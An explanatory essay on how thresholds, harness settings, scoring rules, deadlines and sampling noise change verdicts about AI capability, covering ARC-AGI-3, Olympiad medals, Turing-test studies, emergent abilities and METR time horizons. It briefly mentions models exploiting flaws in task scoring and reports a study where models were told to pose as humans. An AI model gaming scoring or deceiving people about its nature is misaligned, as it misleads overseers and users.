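# How cutoff dates and threshold choices change verdicts on AI capability

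## What a verdict on AI capability is made of

Most people learn about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) through verdicts, which are yes-or-no or category judgements about what AI can do. Examples are "this model performs at human level" and "this model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards". Each verdict depends on measurements and on choices about where to draw a line and when to measure. A different choice can change the verdict even when the model has not changed.

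The measurements usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Verdicts are mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many of these models now work as agents, taking actions towards a goal one at a time and receiving the result of each before choosing the next.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched the frontier model GPT-6 Astra. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, meaning it leaves almost no room for a better score. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in small, unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. The same day, ARC Prize, which makes the test, published two scores for the model, 99.9% and 62.7%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

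Both runs used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The claim of saturation is therefore true only when Astra runs with its maker's memory features, which are missing from the standard harness that every competitor gets. ARC Prize now reports both runs, treating one as a comparison of models under identical minimal conditions and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. OpenAI mentioned the changed settings in a footnote to its post.

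### The parts

A verdict on AI capability has six parts, though people rarely state them all: the ability being judged, the measure, the threshold, the measurement window, the date and the person who judges.

ARC Prize wants to know how close AI has come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But it measures something much narrower, which is how many actions an agent needs to finish each level of a game, compared with people. Psychometricians ask whether a measure like this has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks construct validity down into checks that an evaluator can carry out, such as whether the test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to score, and whether scores predict performance in real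 use. ARC Prize acknowledges that its coverage is limited, because its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most real-world tasks.

A measure can be accurate without measuring the ability in question. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of driverless cars, whose operators report crashes and "disengagements", the occasions when the automated system hands control to a human or a human takes over. A low count doesn't show that a car is safer until someone has established how the count relates to safety, because a fleet that keeps to quiet streets will log few events even if it drives badly. *Position* (2025) asks evaluators to write down what a higher score is supposed to mean. An average over questions and an estimate of which skills a model has mastered are different quantities and can't be compared directly.

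The measure also includes settings that seldom appear in the headline. Astra scored 96.7% in the provider adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. An earlier OpenAI post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

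The threshold is the value a measurement must reach for the verdict to change. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that evaluators should set it while they design the test. In its cybersecurity example, a model reaches the threshold if it succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and does damage. A team that has already seen a result of 9% will easily find reasons to set the threshold at 8% or 12%.

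A measurement window is the span of dates, models or test items that a result comes from. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% was for the public games, but it scored 7.8% on the "semi-private" ones, which ARC Prize holds back. The date matters even more here. The table shows semi-private scores for March and July from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for September from ARC Prize, and for December from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

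| Model | Scores as of (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at the test's launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the spring it was fair to say that frontier models couldn't do this, but by the autumn that was wrong. No single model is best in December, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads in one column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other.

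The last component of a verdict is who makes it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes auditing who wrote a criterion, who may revise it, who certifies the result and who profits from a particular answer. A company with a stake in the answer may still be right, but its criterion is a weaker public standard. This matters for capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards under a company's own safety rules. OpenAI wrote the definition of its "Critical" level for cyberattack skills, announced before Astra's release that it could not rule that level out, and declared at launch that Astra had met it.

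### How far the date moves when the threshold moves

Suppose an ability starts at *a* and rises by *b* every month, so that after *t* months it stands at *a* + *bt*. It crosses a threshold *c* at

*t* = (*c* − *a*) / *b*

A small increase in the threshold delays the crossing date by that increase divided by *b*. If the best score on a test climbs five points a month, raising the threshold from 80% to 85% delays the crossing by one month. At half a point a month, the delay is ten months.

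Some measures of AI ability grow by doubling instead. A quantity that starts at *x* and doubles every *T* months reaches the threshold *c* at

*t* = *T* × log₂(*c* / *x*)

This is the straight-line formula applied to the logarithm of the quantity. Doubling *c* adds one to its logarithm, so it delays the crossing by exactly *T*, whatever the quantity's starting value.

The faster AI progresses, the less the choice of threshold changes the date when AI meets it. In a hypothetical case, two people want to know when AI will be able to carry out a long piece of work on its own. One counts work as long if it would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the other sets the threshold at 80. If the length of work that AI can manage doubles every four months, their dates will be four months apart. If it doubles every twelve months, they will be a year apart.

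Something close to this has happened with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* re-analyses the horizons published by the evaluation group METR and estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months. It also argues that the horizons neglect how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, but that correcting this would shift timelines by no more than about a year. The shift is small because, at 4.3 months per doubling, even a tenfold error in the horizon amounts to only about 14 months of progress. Uncertainty in individual measurements also looks smaller in months. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times, or from about nine months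 of progress above the estimate to about five.

Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that people who count computer operations disagree on whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two. For a threshold stated in operations, this choice can also change the count by a factor of two, which is equivalent to one doubling time.

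Records on a single benchmark arrive in jumps, with new models, so the smooth formulas can mislead in both directions. The best earlier ARC-AGI-3 score in OpenAI's launch table was 30.2%, by Claude Opus 5. Among the models in that table, thresholds of 35% and 60% were first passed on the same day in September, while a threshold of 65% in the standard harness was passed only by a later model. Fast progress also makes measured levels go out of date sooner. Three months after a measurement, the frontier is about 1.7 times the measured value if the doubling time is four months, and 1.2 times if it is twelve.

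### Deadlines

A fixed deadline makes the verdict sensitive to the threshold again. Suppose AI can manage 20 hours of work on 1 January and this doubles every four months, reaching 40 hours on 1 May and 80 hours on 1 September. If the question is whether AI will reach the threshold by the end of June, the person with the 40-hour threshold should answer yes and the person with the 80-hour threshold should answer no. The verdict changes at about 57 hours, so someone who chose 50 hours and someone who chose 60 would give opposite answers, even though AI would cross their thresholds only about a month apart.

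In practice nobody knows the crossing date, so a forecaster gives a probability. Let the forecaster's uncertainty about the date follow a bell curve with median *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let *D* be the deadline. Then

P(yes) = Φ((*D* − *m*) / *s*)

where Φ stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With the deadline at the median, the chance of "yes" is 50%. Now let *s* be eight months and grant three extra months. The deadline moves 3/8 of a standard deviation past the median, and the chance of "yes" rises to about 65%. A question writer who picks the end of March over the end of December, perhaps without much thought, has turned an even bet into one with odds of nearly two to one. For a forecaster who is much less sure of the date, with a standard deviation of two years, the same three months would bring only 55%.

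Thresholds enter the formula through *m*. With the same eight-month spread, doubling the threshold while keeping the deadline at the old median lowers the chance of "yes" from 50% to about 31% if the doubling time is four months, and to about 7% if it is twelve months.

Parties to an agreement sometimes drop the threshold and keep only a date. OpenAI's contract terms once contained a trigger that depended on reaching AGI. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a fixed term has replaced it. The fixed term determines when the obligations end without requiring anyone to decide what AGI is.

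### Facts, lines and what the lines stand for

Some disputes about AI capability are about facts, and better records can end them. After Astra's launch, people circulated a comparison of 99.9% for the new model against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology news site TNW had printed it too, but its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that the higher figure came from the provider adapter and the lower one from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. TNW also relayed a finding by the magazine Fortune that OpenAI had altered five published metrics after launch. A rival model's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Any score has a standard error, the typical distance between one measured result and the average of many repetitions. OpenAI told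 Fortune that noise of a few points is normal, but a change of nearly ten points is harder to attribute to noise alone.

People can also agree on every number but set different thresholds, as with "human level" on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human reference for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least that efficiently. But OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, presumably because many testers did not finish everything. Astra's 62.7% is above that average and below the benchmark's human reference, though the 48% and the 62.7% come from different sets of games.

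*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI, shows a similar split. The two models in the title top Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but when Hong tested them and four others on tasks from the group's own work, none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

The most stubborn disagreements are about what passing a threshold shows. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but denies that it proves AGI, because he expects plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize, which built the test, doesn't claim AGI either, and neither disputes the score. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions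 based on task performance, but failed under those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills or on its whole profile of mental abilities. It couldn't be judged under definitions based on economic value without data on replaced labour. One person did the scoring, so the details are open to argument. Aguilera Briones concludes that more evidence about capabilities can't be relied on to settle the dispute. That seems right for a system that meets some definitions and fails others, though there would be much less to argue about if a system met them all.

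In the same month, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, neither named a definition, test or threshold, so no score could prove either wrong.

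## Pass marks: how a score becomes a yes or a no

A stated threshold would make a claim like Brockman's or Huang's checkable, but reporting only a pass or fail leaves out information. A pass mark of 85% separates scores of 84% and 86% but treats 86% and 99% the same. Someone who hears only "passed" can't tell how close the score was or what conditions the system worked under. This matters little when the score is far from the pass mark, but people argue most about systems close to it, where a single point or rule can decide the verdict.

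### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four problems perfectly and scored 28 out of 42. Gold started at 29, so Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) claimed silver. In 2025 gold started at 35, and *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that score for a new version of the company's Gemini model. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model of its own.

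The medal lines below come from IMO's *Results*, the contest's official record, and for 2026 from British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Contest | Top AI score announced | Gold from | Silver from | Bronze from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| 2025 | 35 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 42 | 29 | 23 | 16 |

The medal cutoffs move because a jury sets them after the exam, based on the students' scores. Myers (2026) describes the rules in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*. At most half the contestants get medals, unless two-thirds of the jury agree to give more, and the numbers of golds, silvers and bronzes should be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, so about the top twelfth get gold. Since 2015 the jury has voted on the numbers of medals without seeing which scores they correspond to.

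A score of 28 would have earned gold in six of the sixteen contests from 2010 to 2025, but DeepMind's systems might not have scored that high in those years. In 2021, gold started at only 24, but the paper was also harder. Contestants earned 28% of the available points on average, compared with 44% in 2025. A medal ranks a contestant among that year's students, which corrects for how hard the paper was for them. This correction works poorly for AI because different problems are hard for it. When the evaluation project MathArena tested publicly available models, none solved the 2025 problem that was easiest for humans.

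Myers compares the jury's choices with the results of several mechanical rules. For 2024, the rules give either 58 golds, which is what the jury awarded, or 46, and 28 points would have been silver under all of them. The 2025 result was more sensitive to the cutoff. According to a blog post quoted by the forum user ilreb, 46 contestants scored exactly 35. The IMO has no tie-breaks, so raising the gold cutoff by one point would have cut the number of golds from 72 to 26, and Google's and OpenAI's scores of 35 would have earned silver. A twelfth of the field was about 52, and the jury chose the nearer number, 72, as every rule in Myers's comparison would have.

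The medals were also a rough guide to what the systems could do. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by the coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". In 2025, the AI systems solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25 and missed the one rated 50. Any system able to solve a 25 but not a 50 would have scored 35 points, whether it was barely good enough or close to solving everything. AlphaProof, which won silver in 2024, had solved a problem rated 40, which was harder than any solved by the two systems that won gold in 2025. Epoch AI did think the new models were more reliable, since they had only one submission per problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

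### The clock and the marker

The 2024 systems finished one point short of gold, but they might not have won any medal under the students' time limit. Students work in two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. PC Gamer's *Google's AI solved four out of six problems* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped to mark the answers, as saying that students with that much time per problem would have scored higher. If only work finished within the sessions had counted, the systems would have been sure of only one solved problem, based on the published details. That would have earned them seven points, and bronze started at 16.

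In 2025 both companies kept to the contest's time limit. Gemini worked from the ordinary wording of the problems. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's researcher Alexander Wei, who described two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. But a time limit restricts a computer much less than it restricts a student. Gemini explored many possible solutions in parallel, and a company that wants more thinking done in four and a half hours can add machines. Google had also given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on approaching Olympiad questions.

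The marking also differed. IMO coordinators, who mark the students' papers, graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired its own panel. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the company's statement that three former medallists marked each proof and had to agree. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that Google's solutions were worth 35 points, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes his warning that the organisation couldn't validate the methods, the amount of computing used or whether humans had helped. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking for marks on the spot, with no agreed rules for AI entries.

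Which models people had in mind mattered even more. *MathArena* (2025) reports that the models it evaluated scored below 40% on the same six problems, which is less than 17 points and under the bronze line of 19. So in the summer of 2025, it was true both that AI had won Olympiad gold and that the best publicly available AI hadn't earned a medal. Such details were relevant to a disagreement between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who had publicly committed to different probabilities of an AI gold by 2025.

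In 2026 the medal cutoff stopped mattering for the top AI systems, because a perfect score earns gold wherever the jury sets the cutoff. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42. Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, the companies got the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to answer within a time limit, and only seven of the 666 students matched the result. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four other leading systems and reported 42 for each. Whether a system gets a perfect score can still depend on the test conditions. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 42 in Das's test, but Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026)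 reports that it scored 35 on the same problems in different software.

### Fooling a third of the judges

The best-known pass mark in AI began as a forecast. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing imagined an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play this game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Later organisers turned this prediction into a rule that a machine passes the Turing test if it fools 30% of its judges in five minutes. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

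In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing ten of 30 judges (33%) at an event in London that it was human. The organisers required more than 30%, so it would have failed with nine. The same program had scored 29% at an event in 2012. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language, which gave judges a reason to excuse odd answers and made the five-minute test even easier.

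Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, ran a much more careful version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their 284 participants were students and online workers. Each interrogator held two typed conversations side by side for five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then chose which was the human. If interrogators could not tell a system from a person, they would choose it half the time. Each of the two newest models took part in two versions. One was given only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, and the other was also told to play a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

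| System | Chosen as the human | Passes at 30%? | Passes at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | yes | no |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | yes | no |
| ELIZA | 23% | no | no |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | no | no |

GPT-4.5 passes at a 30% threshold with or without the persona, but at 50% it passes only with the persona. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, scored 23%, which suggests that 30% is a very low bar for this design. Half is a more natural standard, though GPT-4.5's score is still puzzling. Interrogators picked the persona version over a real person almost three times in four, so the real people had less of whatever the interrogators were looking for. Llama's 56% was not statistically distinguishable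 from 50%, which is a pass if the question is whether people can tell the difference, but inconclusive if the question is whether the model does better than a person.

What a 50% pass mark means also depends on the test's design. In an earlier test by Jones and Bergen, each interrogator talked to only one partner and judged whether it was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time, so GPT-4 passes if the threshold is 50% but fails if the threshold is the human score.

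I would not call the persona cheating, since Turing's game is about pretending.

People wrote the script, though, so the 73% measures how GPT-4.5 performed with that script rather than on its own.

### A limit on cost

A spending limit can also determine whether a model reaches a pass mark. ARC Prize's oldest test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test taker infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize had offered a grand prize for scoring 85%. In December 2024 it published two results for o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. Within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%.

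The 85% pass mark fell between the two scores. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of computing, which is a guess from only two points, o3 would have reached 85% at a little under 60 times the smaller budget. Someone who thought that budget reasonable would have said that o3 met the standard, while someone who cared about efficiency would have said it fell well short.

Neither run was eligible for the prize, which required a different, fully private set of puzzles, limited hardware, no internet access and published code. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model from the December one. It scored 53% at medium effort in ARC Prize's tests, so the claim that "o3 beat 85%" was wrong about the released product.

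People can also overlook which puzzles a score is based on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first showed scores on ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles. The company then replaced those scores with scores on the semi-private puzzles and corrected its account of the training data, which had included the public ones.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026 at both effort settings tested, so the benchmark now has little room left to separate the best models. On its successor, ARC-AGI-2, the same model scored 90.4% at maximum effort and 88.3% one setting lower. Both scores pass a threshold of 85%, but only the first passes 90%. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score in December 2026 is 81.2% in the standard harness and 100% with a provider's own memory features, so applying the old 85% threshold would again produce both a no and a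 yes, as it did in December 2024.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Whether a system reaches a pass mark depends partly on the scoring rule. In Cline's Olympiad test, the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved three problems completely and got nine points for partial work on the other three. Its total of 30 was enough for gold in 2026. If only complete solutions had counted, it would have scored 21 points and earned bronze. DeepMind's systems solved four problems completely in 2024 but earned silver.

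All-or-nothing scoring can also change how progress appears. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored near zero, or no better than guessing, while larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and noted that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This worried people concerned with AI safety, because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

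Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Their argument starts from simple arithmetic. Suppose an answer consists of *L* symbols and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Under exact matching, where one wrong symbol means no credit, the chance of scoring is

P(exact match) = *p*^*L*

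Under partial credit, the expected score is just *p*. For an answer of ten symbols:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Partial credit | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Under exact matching, a model looks useless while its accuracy per symbol rises steadily from 50% to 80%, and further improvement then looks like a breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with models of the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong symbols instead of wrong answers, the sharp jumps became smooth curves. A test of 100 questions is too small to distinguish 0.1% accuracy from zero, but with larger test sets they found that the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities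 appeared under just two scoring rules: exact matching and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the right option gets the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergence" on purpose in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

Wei answered in a 2023 blog post that exact matching is often what people care about. If someone asks for 15 plus 23, an answer of 37 is wrong even though its first digit is right. This seems right to me as a point about usefulness, but it doesn't change the arithmetic in the argument Wei was answering.

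A user who needs every step of a long calculation to be right will see a real jump in results, even if the underlying skill has improved steadily for years. The dispute is partly about whether "ability" means that skill or getting the whole calculation right.

Later work suggests that the metric explains many of the jumps, though probably not all. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Shengding Hu and colleagues measured very low success rates by sampling answers until a model got one right. They found steady improvement in small models that ordinary tests score at zero, and could use it to predict a larger model's coding performance. On some tasks, however, improvement sped up more than a standard scaling curve allows. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models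 by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On several tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value. The pattern held with a continuous metric, which is hard to explain as an effect of harsh scoring.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and other colleagues examine why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. The probability a model gives the right option may rise predictably, but forecasting its score also requires forecasting how it spreads the remaining probability over the wrong options. A model that gives the right option 40% picks it if the three others have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%.

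Tracking a finer measure alongside the pass mark can give warning that a model is close to crossing it. In the ten-symbol example, a pass mark of 50% under exact matching corresponds to about 93% accuracy per symbol. A model with an exact-match score of 11% seems far from passing, but an observer who also knows the per-symbol rate can see that it has risen from 50% to 80% and needs another 13 points.

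### Luck near the line

Even with the conditions and the scoring rule fixed, a score is partly luck. Treat the questions on a test as a random draw from a large pool, and let *p* be the share of the whole pool that a system would get right. On *n* questions its score has a standard error of

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a system's true success rate is 85%, the standard error of its score on a 100-question test is about 3.6 points. Scores of 82% and 88% are both unremarkable for such a system, and it has about a 43% chance of scoring below 85% on any one test. Reducing the standard error to one point would take nearly 1,300 questions.

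By this measure, several famous passes were narrow. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 had 100 puzzles, so o3's 87.5% was less than one standard error above the prize threshold. Eugene Goostman's 33% came from 30 judges, so the standard error was almost nine points, while the margin above the pass mark was about three.

The errors don't cancel out when many systems try. A system with a true rate of 82% has about a 26% chance of scoring 85 or more on 100 questions. Now let ten such systems each sit their own independent test. The chance that at least one of them reaches 85 is

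1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

So somebody will almost certainly announce a pass, although none of the ten systems deserves one. The system that passes will be the luckiest, and it would probably score near 82% if tested again.

First crossings tend to come too early because they depend on the highest score so far, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the system's true ability. Suppose one new system appears each month, each answers a fresh set of 100 questions, and the true rate rises by one point a month. The chance that some system scores 85 before any system's true rate reaches 85% is about 85%, and the first such score is more likely than not to come at least three months early. If the true rate rises by five points a month, say from 75% to 80% to 85%, the chance of a premature crossing drops to about 14%, because fewer systems have true rates just below the line.

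In practice, systems usually take the same test, and if the questions happen to be hard, they are hard for all of them. This makes at least one undeserved pass less likely than if the scores were independent. If each system has a 26% chance of an undeserved pass, the chance of at least one among ten is 95% with independent scores, about 70% with a correlation of 0.5 between scores, and 26% with perfectly correlated scores.

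Several systems can also pass a test through the same luck, which makes their passes look like confirmation. At the 2025 Olympiad, Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five problems, and so did a system from the company Harmonic that writes formal proofs. Success by three systems from different teams seems like strong evidence, but all three benefited from a paper with five easy-to-medium problems. A more typical paper, with two hard problems, might have kept all three from getting perfect scores on five.

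Selection also happens within a single system when only its best attempts count. Cline ran each model several times on the 2026 Olympiad and kept the best score on each problem. If a model solves a problem half the time, the best of three attempts will show it as solved seven times in eight. DeepSeek V4 Flash cleared the gold line by one point under this rule, with other AI models marking the answers, so its "gold" shows what it can do at its luckiest. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 42 on the same test is much more reliable, because other groups got the same score with different settings.

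Evaluators can also record a crossing too late, either because they test a system late or because a faulty setup keeps its score below its real ability. Cline had to repair its own software after the first round because failed tool calls were lowering models' scores. OpenAI nearly tripled an older model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, without changing the model. Setup errors like these can be larger than the few points that come from sampling luck. A first crossing is therefore probably early on a well-run test with many entrants, but it may be months late on a test that few people have tried to do well on.

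## How the required success rate changes the measured time horizon

A model's time horizon depends on how often the model must succeed before a task counts as within its reach. METR publishes horizons for two success rates, 50% and 80%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025). Based on the same test runs, GPT-5 can therefore do an hour's programming work if the required success rate is 50%, but not if it is 80%.

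### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that begins with timing people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete computer tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is distorted less by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean would be. These people are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a freelancer or a new hire two hours, and someone who already knew the code less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's figure instead.

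METR then uses a small separate set of tasks to choose a harness for the model, and has the model attempt every task in the main set, usually six or eight times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers check successes in which the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. How long the model takes doesn't matter. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

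The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the *h* and *b* that make the model's actual results most probable. Solving for the length gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

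*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is *h*. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, and how much this shortens the horizon depends on the slope.

Claude Opus 4.5 makes a good example. The blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its slope as 0.40 per doubling of task length. Dividing the slope by the natural logarithm of 2 puts it in the formula's units, so *b* is about 0.58 and 1/*b* about 1.73. The 80% horizon is then 289 × (1/4)^1.73, or about 26 minutes. GPT-5's two published horizons imply a steeper slope, with *b* at about 0.8. Applying the formula to both models gives this:

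| Required success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 26 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 6 min |
| 95% | 4 min | 2 min |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 6 seconds |

At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5 looks like a great advance over GPT-5, which came out a few months earlier, because its time horizon is twice as long. At 80% the two models are level, and at slightly higher success rates GPT-5 has the longer horizon. Both fits are too uncertain to give much confidence in the order at 90%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

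The required success rate also changes the date at which AI is judged to reach a given task length. Raising it from 50% to 80% divides GPT-5's horizon by 5.5 and Opus 4.5's by 11, or about 2.5 and 3.5 doublings. At the 4.3 months per doubling mentioned earlier, AI reaches any given task length roughly 11 to 15 months later at 80% than at 50%. The growth rate is less sensitive to the required success rate. If every model had the same slope, changing the success rate would multiply all horizons by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged, and METR does find very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

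At its 50% horizon, a model also tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result, compared with about 60% expected from independent attempts under a simple logistic model. A model can therefore be dependable for one user and useless for another, depending on which tasks their work resembles, even though its horizon is the same for both.

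### Where the curve runs out of data

In March 2026 the statistician Alexander Barry examined for METR how much the time horizons depend on choices in the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, was the most sensitive to these choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in its software, a penalty that made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

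Barry took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This hypothetical model does at least as well as the real one on every task, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

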